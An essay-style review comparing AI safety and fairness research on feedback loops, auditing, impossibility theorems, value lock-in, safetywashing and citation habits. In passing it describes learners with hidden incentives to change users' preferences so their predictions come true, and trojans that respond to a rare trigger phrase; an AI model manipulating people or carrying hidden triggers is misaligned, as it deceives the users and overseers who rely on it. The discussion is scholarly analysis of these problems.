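The safety paper overlaps most clearly with performative prediction, where an algorithm's outputs change the distribution of its data. In the coin example, a model that is simply retrained on the latest data ends up at the stable point, because retraining treats the data as given. In the safety researchers' terms, the incentive to exaggerate is present but hidden. The optimal model does exaggerate. Miller and colleagues want to find such models, while Krueger and colleagues want to stop learners from finding them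 by accident. Both aims can be right, because a city that forecasts traffic accidents would be glad to reduce them, but a news site shouldn't make its readers more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is used. In the news simulation, some users who have lost interest stay away even after the old recommender is restored, so the data depend on what happened before. Auto-induced shift is the broader idea in this respect, but the theory of performative prediction has theorems that the safety paper lacks.

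| Paper | What the system changes | Does it learn from the result? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Which crimes enter the records | Yes | Patrols that don't match crime |
| Liu and colleagues | People's credit scores | No, the model has one round | Fairness rules that do harm |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Any data the model predicts | Yes, by retraining | Whether retraining settles, and how well |
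| Krueger and colleagues | Who uses a service and what they like | Yes | A learner that gains by changing people |

The remedies also differ. Discarding records corrects for where the police have looked, because the true crime rate can still be recovered. But if a recommender has changed what people like, reweighting the data won't restore their old interests.

### Dates and reference lists

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo and colleagues, cites Lum and Isaac, Ensign and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. One reason may be that Moritz Hardt worked on both *Performative Prediction* and the lending paper by Liu and colleagues. *Performative Prediction* does not cite the 2020 safety paper by Krueger and colleagues, even in a revision from March 2021. The safety paper cites neither *Performative Prediction* nor the three earlier works. The two fairness papers cite no safety research, but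 the main safety papers on this subject came later.

Krueger and colleagues write that they are "far from the first to study" auto-induced shift, and they give earlier examples from medicine and online recommendation. In one, asthma patients appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this prediction and treated them less would make the prediction false. For self-fulfilling predictions, they cite a 2017 safety paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. They also cite Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book on racism in search engines, so they had at least some contact with research on social harms.

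The safety researchers and the theorists probably worked independently. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues described the incentive problem in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper for a workshop on safe machine learning where Krueger (2019) gave a talk on 6 May. *Performative Prediction* appeared nine months later, in February 2020, so the safety researchers can't have taken their basic idea from it, though their longer paper followed it by seven months. The theorists could have seen the workshop paper, which Bova (2019) presented in Cambridge two days after the talk, with the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee and learns to wake them up. But nothing in *Performative Prediction* suggests that the theorists knew of the workshop paper, and they trace their work to other sources.

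Those sources are older than any of the papers here. Social scientists already used the word "performativity" for the way economic theories can shape the markets they describe, and Perdomo and colleagues cite a 2007 book on the subject edited by Donald MacKenzie, Fabian Muniesa and Lucia Siu. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) names economic forecasting and strategic classification as the two inspirations for performative prediction. Strategic classification is the study of people who change their details to get a better result from a classifier.

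Fairness research and learning theory have since grown closer. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) covers performative prediction alongside work on fairness and strategic behaviour. It notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to a model, while other approaches start from what people want. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, includes a retraining method meant to protect underrepresented groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites both Liu and colleagues and papers on fairness under performative prediction.

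This case is closer to multiple discovery than any of the earlier ones, but only for the general idea that the safety paper shares with *Performative Prediction*. Krueger and colleagues say that others had studied the phenomenon, so their term for it is a relabelling. Their work on hidden incentives makes the two papers a partial match overall. The policing paper is also a partial match, but the failure to cite it is harder to excuse, because Ensign and colleagues had published it more than three years before the 2020 safety paper and it had appeared at the first FAccT conference. However, there is no evidence that the safety researchers were unaware of it, so the evidence does not establish reinvention.

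## Where did ideas cross with credit, and where is the match only apparent?

Fairness researchers had audited commercial AI products for years before Anthropic and OpenAI promised, in September 2026, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If the people behind these promises had ignored that experience, auditing would be the clearest reinvention so far. The two kinds of auditing are very similar in places, partly because both groups copied older industries. Elsewhere, researchers have credited their sources when they carried ideas between the fields, and some apparent matches are weaker than they first seem.

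### What fairness auditors had learned

An algorithm audit tests a system against a standard, such as equal accuracy for men and women. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photo, and published the results with the companies' names. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Naming companies in public seems to work, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2018, so we can't tell how much they had improved without being named.

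These auditors only had to send in photos and count the mistakes. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, the earlier versions or the reasons for a design. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues proposed that a company's own staff audit a system while it is still in development, and keep documents from every stage. Much of their proposal came from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Internal auditors see more than outsiders, but they work for the same company as the people they check.

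New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and effective from 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for a company that sells software for these audits, discuss the reliability of the data as one of the law's limitations in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

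For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted these documents is breaking the law or is exempt.

The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 50 get a good result, and the other 50 get a bad one and decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Readers would see 50 clean audits and conclude that hiring tools are fair. Ethics researchers still draw on the study. For example, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) cites it in examining what vendors tell public bodies about their AI products.

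### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety researchers talk more often about evaluations than about audits. Nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research measure what a model can do and flag cases where it behaves badly, often without an agreed pass-or-fail standard.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the auditor's access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, so they can also mount stronger attacks or retrain the model to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the training data, the methods and the company's own test results.

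The 2018 photo test worked as a black-box audit because Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to show that a fault existed, and enough wrong answers could show that. Safety evaluators often want to show that a fault is absent, which is much harder from outside. If a trojan responds to one phrase in a billion, a million random prompts have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger for safety evaluations than for many fairness audits.

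Casper and colleagues published their paper at FAccT, where *Null Compliance* appeared the same year. They evidently knew where auditing research was happening and chose to join it, so independent reinvention is unlikely. Calling the paper a credited transfer would still require checking which of its points it attributes to earlier auditors.

The September pledges would give outside evaluators more access than most have had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and assess the training process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s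 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said that the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Embedded evaluators would ease the trade-off Raji and colleagues faced in 2020, because they could see what employees see without working for the company. One of Amodei's reasons also matches a lesson from New York. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

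The pledges don't settle how independent the evaluators will be. Nobody has yet decided who will pay them or whom they will report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who told CNBC that the problem is money, co-wrote the paper on runaway feedback in policing, so at least one fairness researcher is taking part in the debate. Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI has dismissed three employees for what it calls violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

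Illinois went further than a pledge in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

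| | New York City's law | Illinois's law | September pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers with automated hiring tools, largely by their own judgement | Developers above fixed thresholds | Companies that volunteer |
| What outsiders check | Selection rates by race and sex | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own safety framework | Safety practices, training and alignment |
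| Access | Largely up to the auditor | Necessary materials, under security rules | Like an employee's |
| What the public sees | Audit results | Summary and redacted report | Not settled |

The Illinois thresholds avoid much of New York's problem. Few companies will meet them, and most of those will be well known, so a missing audit will be easy to notice. But while the Act lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, it lets each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One company might stop a release when a model gives any useful help with a biological weapon, and another only when the model can guide a novice through every step. Both could pass the audit by following their own rules. New York's law at least requires every auditor to calculate the same ratio.

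The Act also covers a different kind of harm. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A health-care model that denied help to thousands of patients through a biased proxy would not qualify, because the harm would be spread over many separate decisions.

Statutes and company pledges don't normally cite research, so a missing reference proves little, and it's more useful to look at who shaped them. Capitol News Illinois reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and a group called Secure AI, partly by clarifying what the audit should include and who may carry it out. Anthropic, which the law will regulate, therefore certainly contributed, and fairness researchers may have done so earlier. In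 June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also called for mandatory outside testing. His model was the American aviation regulator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

Raji and colleagues had also looked to aerospace, so both groups could have learned from the same industry. Auditing is a partial match, since it raises the same questions about access, independence and disclosure in both fields but involves different harms and standards. The evidence doesn't show that anyone in safety came to these questions without knowing about the earlier audits.

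### Two sets of impossible demands

Both fields also use theorems that show a set of reasonable demands to be incompatible. Alexandra Chouldechova and a group led by Jon Kleinberg separately proved the fairness theorems in 2016 and 2017. These theorems concern scores such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, receive scores, and half of group A will reoffend but only a fifth of group B.

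| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders who are flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who are flagged | 20% | 5% |

By the first two percentages, the tool treats the groups alike. But an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get a flag. This follows from an equation in Chouldechova's paper, which can be written as

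F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, s the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and F the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, F must also differ between them, unless the tool flags no non-reoffenders or no reoffenders. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe note in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that designers therefore have to choose a definition of fairness, with little guidance on which one.

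Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) applies an older family of theorems to AI systems that make decisions about human lives. Eckersley credits them to "ethicists", but he means moral philosophers who study population ethics, above all Gustaf Arrhenius. A simple case comes from Derek Parfit. Compare three populations:

- A: a million people with a well-being of 10.
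- A+: the same million, plus another million with a well-being of 2.
- B: two million people with a well-being of 7.

Adding lives worth living doesn't seem to make things worse, so A+ is at least as good as A. B has a higher average than A+ and is more equal, so B is better than A+. Yet many people think A is better than B, because repeating this reasoning leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. No system can score the populations consistently with all three judgements, because A would have to score higher than itself.

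Eckersley concludes that AI systems shouldn't have a fixed objective function when lives are at stake. One alternative is to let them be uncertain which ordering of the three populations is right. Every ordering breaks at least one of the three judgements, so however a system divides its belief among the orderings, the chances of breaking each judgement add up to at least 1. At least one of those chances must then be a third or more. Eckersley proves results of this kind about how much uncertainty a system must have to avoid dismissing any of the judgements outright.

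His paper brings ideas from moral philosophy into AI safety and credits their source. It resembles the fairness theorems only in the form of its argument. The conflict between definitions of fairness depends on facts about the world and disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, while the population theorems don't depend on any data. Uncertainty would also help defendants less, because a court that can't decide between two definitions of fairness still has to flag somebody.

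### Papers that argue across the divide

Gabriel and Ghazavi apply ideas from fairness research to the alignment debate and cite their sources. Some alignment researchers want a system to learn human values from what people do, so that its designers wouldn't have to choose a moral theory. Gabriel and Ghazavi reply that, as fairness researchers have shown, the designers still have to choose the data, justify that choice and make sure the system doesn't learn unjustified biases. A hiring model that learns from past decisions will also learn past discrimination, and a household robot that learns by watching people has the same problem.

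Gabriel and Ghazavi also object that most technical work assumes one person instructing one system. Suppose a mayor wants lorries sent through the poorest district, and the city's traffic system sends them there. The system is aligned with its operator, but the residents have good reason to complain. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that the people a system affects should be able to endorse the principles behind it, and they credit fairness researchers with often calling for this. Their chapter discusses safety work in similar detail, including *Concrete Problems*, so it counts as a credited transfer. But it is only one chapter, and its subtitle, "from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety", tends to attract readers who already care about both.

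Raji and Roel Dobbe borrowed in the other direction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), and credited the earlier safety paper in their title. They applied its categories to real incidents and concluded that the categories cover many failures but need a wider account of the people and institutions around a system.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, cite Raji and Dobbe for the claim that AI accidents are by-products of basic design choices rather than surprises that emerge from the system. This claim is closer to *Concrete Problems* than it sounds. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues described accidents as unintended behaviour that may arise from poor design, and a designer can fail to intend a result that anyone could have predicted. The two sides disagree mostly about whose choices count. *Concrete Problems* covers objectives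 and training, while its critics also consider who decided to release the system and under what conditions.

Smart and colleagues themselves read 94 papers on value alignment and report that 79 per cent never define values and 82 per cent use people's preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82 per cent figure partly reflects how they chose the papers. They started from four well-known works, all about training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected papers that cite them. A search that began with moral philosophy would presumably have found less reliance on preferences. The 79 per cent figure is also somewhat uncertain, because two readers of the same paper agreed on whether it defined values only about 75 per cent of the time, not far above chance.

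Smart and colleagues, on the ethics side, take much of this criticism from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and they cite it throughout. The argument had already appeared in alignment research, though people often associate it with AI ethics.

### Two kinds of lock-in

Gabriel and Ghazavi use "lock-in" for the way a technology can build in values. Their example is Langdon Winner's 1980 account of the planner Robert Moses, whose low bridges in New York supposedly kept buses from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods away from wealthier public spaces. Other scholars have disputed the story, but it illustrates how values built into a bridge may last for a century, even if laws change much sooner.

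*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, applies a similar idea to language models and calls it "value-lock". A model learns from the text of a certain period. Social movements change how people talk about race or gender, but retraining a large model is expensive, so products that rely on the existing model may keep reproducing older, less inclusive language.

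"Value lock-in" has a different meaning among longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. In a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed a "value lock-in view" of the present era. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines the term as an event after which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. AI could make this possible because software doesn't have to die and can be copied exactly. If a government gave such systems its own values and power over everyone else, it might never lose control.

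Both groups fear that technology could stop moral change, so they share more than a word. But the mechanisms and remedies differ. The lock that Bender and colleagues describe can happen without anyone wanting to preserve old values, and a company can reduce it by retraining the model on better data. It might last five years. In MacAskill's case, somebody or something that nobody can retrain actively defends the values, and the lock might last five million years.

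The first kind could last longer if people wrote with the help of models and later models learned from that writing. Old norms would then survive retraining, much as old patrol patterns survive in crime records. This would make the two ideas more alike, but they would still differ because people could decide to write differently. The match is partial and fairly weak. MacAskill used the phrase first, but people had talked about lock-in of technologies for decades, so the dates are weak evidence of who borrowed from whom.

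Alignment researchers may overlook how values change. Smart and colleagues report that 53 per cent of the alignment papers in their sample treat values as static, but two readers agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time, so other readers could easily have produced a quite different figure.

### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics of AI companies speak of "ethics washing" when a company advertises its principles to improve its image or avoid regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against the European Union's expert group on AI, to which he belonged. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that the group softened them into "critical concerns". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing all moral philosophy as public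 relations.

"Safetywashing" has at least two senses. Adam Scholl used it in a 2022 LessWrong post for work or companies that present themselves as helping with safety but do little for it. In this sense it is mostly a new label for "ethics washing". Both terms follow the pattern of "greenwashing", which environmentalists had used since the 1980s, so safety researchers could have coined theirs without knowing of ethics washing. The emphasis differs a little. Critics in ethics tend to worry that a company will escape regulation, while critics in safety also worry that it will attract talented people who want to reduce risk and put them to work on more powerful models.

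An ethics researcher could call a company's behaviour ethics washing and a safety researcher could call it safetywashing without the two disagreeing. For example, Smart and colleagues write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed to have aligned them with human values. They say nobody had independently evaluated that claim. Amodei's September essay has met similar suspicion. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for," an analyst says in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. That gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate its caution, but also to publicise genuine caution. Embedded evaluators would help to distinguish exaggerated caution from genuine caution if they can report what they find.

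The second sense comes from Richard Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), and concerns measurement. They tested dozens of models on general benchmarks, combined the results into one capability score per model, and checked how closely the models' scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Suppose four models have these scores:

| | Capability | Safety benchmark 1 | Safety benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
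| Model 1 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 41 | 70 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 62 | 40 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 79 | 60 |

The first benchmark ranks the models in order of capability, so its rank correlation with capability is 1, while the second's is 0. A company could improve its score on the first just by building a more capable model, then announce the improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues found that many popular safety benchmarks are closer to the first. Such gains can still be real. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed. But the gain would have come without any safety research, so it isn't evidence that the research is working.

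The second sense of "safetywashing" differs from ethics washing because it doesn't require bad faith. It is closer to a lack of discriminant validity, which Jacobs and Wallach include in their list of questions about measurement. A measure lacks discriminant validity if it varies with things it shouldn't, as a safety benchmark does when it mostly tracks capability. The match is still partial, because "safetywashing" also covers the misleading announcement that a bad measure makes possible.

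## Why do researchers miss or leave out earlier work?

In most of the cases so far, the reference list shows that an earlier work is missing but not why. The authors may never have come across it, which is the only explanation that clearly makes the later work a reinvention. They may instead have read it and forgotten it, thought it too different to mention, or left it out to make their own method look newer.

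There is more evidence that researchers miss earlier work than that they knowingly leave it out. Safety and ethics researchers publish in different places, and researchers in at least one large part of AI cite mostly recent work close to their own. There is plenty of evidence that researchers in the two fields quarrel, but none that this led any particular author to leave out a reference.

### Why a paper goes unread

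People search for the words they already use, so they can miss earlier work when a term has more than one meaning. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs to a model change while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a model on young patients and use it on old ones, in whom the same symptoms still point to the same disease. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, point out that the paper on batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks, used the term for any change in the inputs. That paper became so influential that a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed it first. Safety or ethics researchers who searched the term for older work on changing data would first have found a paper on a different topic.

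This is only one example, but it is direct evidence that a borrowed term can mislead a search. Two names for one idea presumably hinder searches more, since a search for "reward hacking" won't find a paper that only mentions a badly chosen target. How often this happens to safety and ethics researchers is unknown.

AI safety also developed in its own institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of organisations includes non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, along with university centres and company laboratories. According to Häggström, many safety researchers have a background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or in its offshoot longtermism.

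People with a shared background tend to pass on the same reading. Häggström advises newcomers to begin with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), then read one or two recent surveys, and he names three from 2022 and 2023. All five works are about the risks of advanced AI. Someone who followed this advice would have little reason to know what fairness researchers had learned about proxies or feedback. We can't tell from this list what most newcomers read. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide, which misplaces the credit for activation patching, is better evidence that introductions can leave out earlier work.

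Researchers also miss earlier work because of where it appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for safety papers by hand and still left out forum posts, and an ethics researcher with an afternoon to write a related-work section will miss much more. Safety researchers have less of an excuse for missing ethics work, since anyone can search the FAccT and AIES proceedings.

Frank and colleagues found signs of a similar problem between AI and other fields. Fields such as the social sciences haven't increased their citations of AI papers as fast as the number of AI papers has grown. AI researchers increasingly publish at specialised conferences instead of in journals, and industry produces more of the research. Social scientists were particularly unlikely to cite this work. They may not have seen it, or they may have had no use for it. If the number of AI papers doubles because of research on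 image compression, sociologists have no reason to cite AI twice as often.

### Do AI researchers forget older work?

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) gathered the references of 71,568 NLP papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's conferences and journals. About 62 per cent of the cited papers had appeared in the five years before they were cited. The share that were at least ten years old rose to about 30 per cent by 2014, then dropped to about 17.5 per cent in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the success of neural networks.

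The average number of references per paper rose by 42 per cent between 2014 and 2021, which makes the forgetting look faster than it was. If a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, 6 of them were to old work, and by 2021 it would have had 28, with 5 to old work. On these figures, researchers cited nearly as many old papers as before and added a lot of new ones.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, looked for the same trend in 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, using samples from a database of about 240 million papers. They found that the average reference was 9.4 years old in NLP and 9.6 in machine learning, compared with 10.1 in computer science as a whole and 14.9 in history. The share of references to work more than ten years old had fallen from its peak by 12.8 per cent in NLP, 5.5 per cent in machine learning and 2.2 per cent on average across the 20 fields. The paper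 also gives 12.8 per cent as the fall in the average age of NLP references, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

As a field grows, the share of its references that go to older papers can fall even if nobody's citation habits change. Suppose researchers cite at random from papers published in the past 20 years. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, half of their references will be more than ten years old. If output doubles every five years, the numbers of papers from the four five-year periods will be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, so only 3 in 15 references, or 20 per cent, will be that old.

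In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) favor the explanation that AI fields are producing new knowledge ever faster, and that NLP researchers have no special bias against old work. They studied about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022 and found that the average age of references in AI papers had fallen from more than 12 years to less than 7. They found similar trends in all the AI subfields they examined.

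Wahle and colleagues disagree, because they still found a decline after adjusting for the number of papers published each year, V. Their adjusted measure is

average age of references / log(V + 1)

But this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of growth. If the average age of references stays at 10 years while a field grows from 999 papers a year to 9,999, the adjusted figure falls from 3.3 to 2.5 (using logarithms to base 10). They also report that in computer science between 2010 and 2020, the age of references tended to fall as the number of papers rose, with a correlation of −0.54. So the volume of new papers is still a plausible cause, though these studies don't show how much it explains.

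None of these studies shows how much of the uncited work mattered. Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as the tendency to cite too little of the relevant good work from the past, and they say nobody can measure it directly because experts would have to judge which work was relevant. Wahle and colleagues list deliberate omission, forgetting and ignorance as possible causes, but their data can't distinguish between the three.

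### Citing close to home

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 NLP papers to see which fields NLP researchers draw on. About 82 per cent of the citations went to computer science, 7.6 per cent to linguistics, 2.6 per cent to psychology and 1 per cent to sociology. Computer science's share rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020.

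NLP researchers also cite each other more than they used to. In 1980, 5% of their citations were to other NLP papers, and by 2020 it was 40%. But there was much less NLP research to cite in 1980, and the recent share only matches the average for the 23 fields in the study.

The researchers measure the range of fields with a diversity index, which is 1 minus the sum of each field's squared share of citations. The index is 0 if all citations go to one field and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two (1 − (0.25 + 0.25)). For the work that NLP papers cite, the index fell by about 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. The abstract gives a steeper fall, from 0.58 to 0.31, but in the body of the paper 0.31 describes the papers that cite NLP, so it is probably the wrong number to use for what NLP researchers read.

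Psychologists developed much of the theory of construct validity, which would have helped both safety and ethics researchers in the cases described earlier. Yet the share of NLP citations that go to psychology is 5 percentage points below the average for all fields.

Famous papers may make the problem worse. Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers generally drew on a wider range of fields than other papers did, but between 2010 and 2020 they drew on a narrower range. A student who starts from the best-known recent papers and follows their references will therefore find less work from other fields than one in the 1990s would have. This makes it more plausible that recent reading lists lead researchers to miss older work, but the study that found this would count most safety and ethics papers as computer science, so it can't show whether the two fields overlook each other.

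### Knowing a work and not citing it

Some authors probably do know the work they pass over, as Chris Olah and his colleagues seem to have known the research on entanglement. An author may leave work out innocently, either because the idea seems like common knowledge, as Merton described, or because there is no room. NLP conferences used to limit papers to eight pages, including references. In 2008 EMNLP became the first major one to allow an extra page for references, and the field's conferences eventually removed the limit on references. Lack of space is therefore a weaker excuse than it was, at least in NLP.

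A less innocent reason is that researchers are rewarded for novelty. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote in 2018 that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty", and suggested that authors emphasised complicated models and mathematics partly to satisfy reviewers. They also suspected that the field's rapid growth had left it with less experienced reviewers, who might be more likely to demand novelty. They called these explanations speculative, and they were mostly criticising inflated or confusing papers, not missing citations.

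The same incentive could easily lead to missing citations between fields. An author who leaves out an important paper from her own field risks getting a reviewer who knows it. If the paper comes from the other field, her reviewers probably haven't read it, so she can leave it out at little risk and make her method look newer. This is plausible, but nothing in the cases above shows that anyone did it.

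Competition for funding could also discourage researchers from citing earlier work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. An organisation that raises money to work on a neglected problem has some reason not to mention that another field has studied it for years. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't show that this has affected anyone's references, so it remains a conjecture.

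### The quarrel between the fields

Häggström quotes Scott Aaronson's 2022 remark that the AI safety and AI ethics communities "despise each other". He also quotes critics of AI safety. Meredith Whittaker called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell called it "just science fiction". Jack Stilgoe complained that concern about such risks "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", leaving too little attention for harms that people already suffer. Émile Torres argues that safety researchers and the people who want to speed up AI come from the same futurist movements. Torres expects even safety researchers who now want a slowdown to join the race once they think they have solved alignment.

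Häggström expected safety researchers to be equally hostile, but he found only an occasional snide remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons like one by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton called being replaced by AI a more serious threat than bias but added that people must confront bias urgently. Häggström concludes that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics. However, he belongs mostly to the safety side and chose the examples himself. Researchers can also show contempt by ignoring people, and whichever side feels overlooked will probably complain more.

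Both sides of this argument leave things out. Häggström cites no study devoted to the problems ethicists work on, such as bias or privacy. That is understandable in a short essay about a quarrel, but it means his readers see ethicists mainly as opponents. He complains that Timnit Gebru and Torres cut the last 14 words of Hinton's comparison, the part about confronting bias. If he is right, they cited the other side but misrepresented it, and anyone counting citations would record this as contact between the fields.

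Much of the anger rests on the belief that one field gains attention at the other's expense. Häggström discusses two early studies that suggest otherwise. Grunewald examined several measures of attention and resources after two open letters about AI risk in spring 2023, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström notes that neither study is conclusive. Even if the belief is false, it could affect how researchers treat each other's work.

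Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's four modes of engagement suggest how the quarrel could affect citations. The table's last column is an inference from their descriptions, which they didn't test against reference lists.

| Mode | What the two sides do | Likely effect on references |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit each other | Citations, but hostile or selective ones |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality | Few citations |
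| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share venues but pursue separate agendas | Polite mentions, and repetition that nobody notices |
| Critical bridging | Map their disagreements and look for shared problems | Citations that make use of the work |

They see some value in confrontation, because a well-informed critic can expose assumptions the other side takes for granted. But they warn that animosity confuses and alienates newcomers. A student who is told early on that the other field is worthless may never read it, and so won't know what she has missed. Hostility can therefore cause ignorance as well as deliberate omission, which makes it harder to tell the two apart.

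Hostility between the two fields seems to explain few of the missing citations in technical papers. In the cases about proxies and feedback, most of the omissions are in papers from 2016 to 2020, before the surge of complaints that followed the open letters of 2023. Each field also left out the other's work. Krueger and colleagues did not cite the fairness research on policing, and Thomas and Uminsky did not cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

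### Missing citations in AI-written mathematics

Human authors rarely publish a record of what they read and then left out. OpenAI released something like one for a small part of a collection of AI-written mathematics. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related papers, with shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 groups that deal with prominent problems.

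For each group, Xie had another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, read a manuscript, pick out some of its main ideas, usually no more than three, and compare them with earlier work. For 10 of the 38 groups, the resulting table lists a close predecessor that the manuscript didn't cite. Xie also used the reasoning summaries for nine groups, and in two of these, earlier work appears in the summary but not in the paper.

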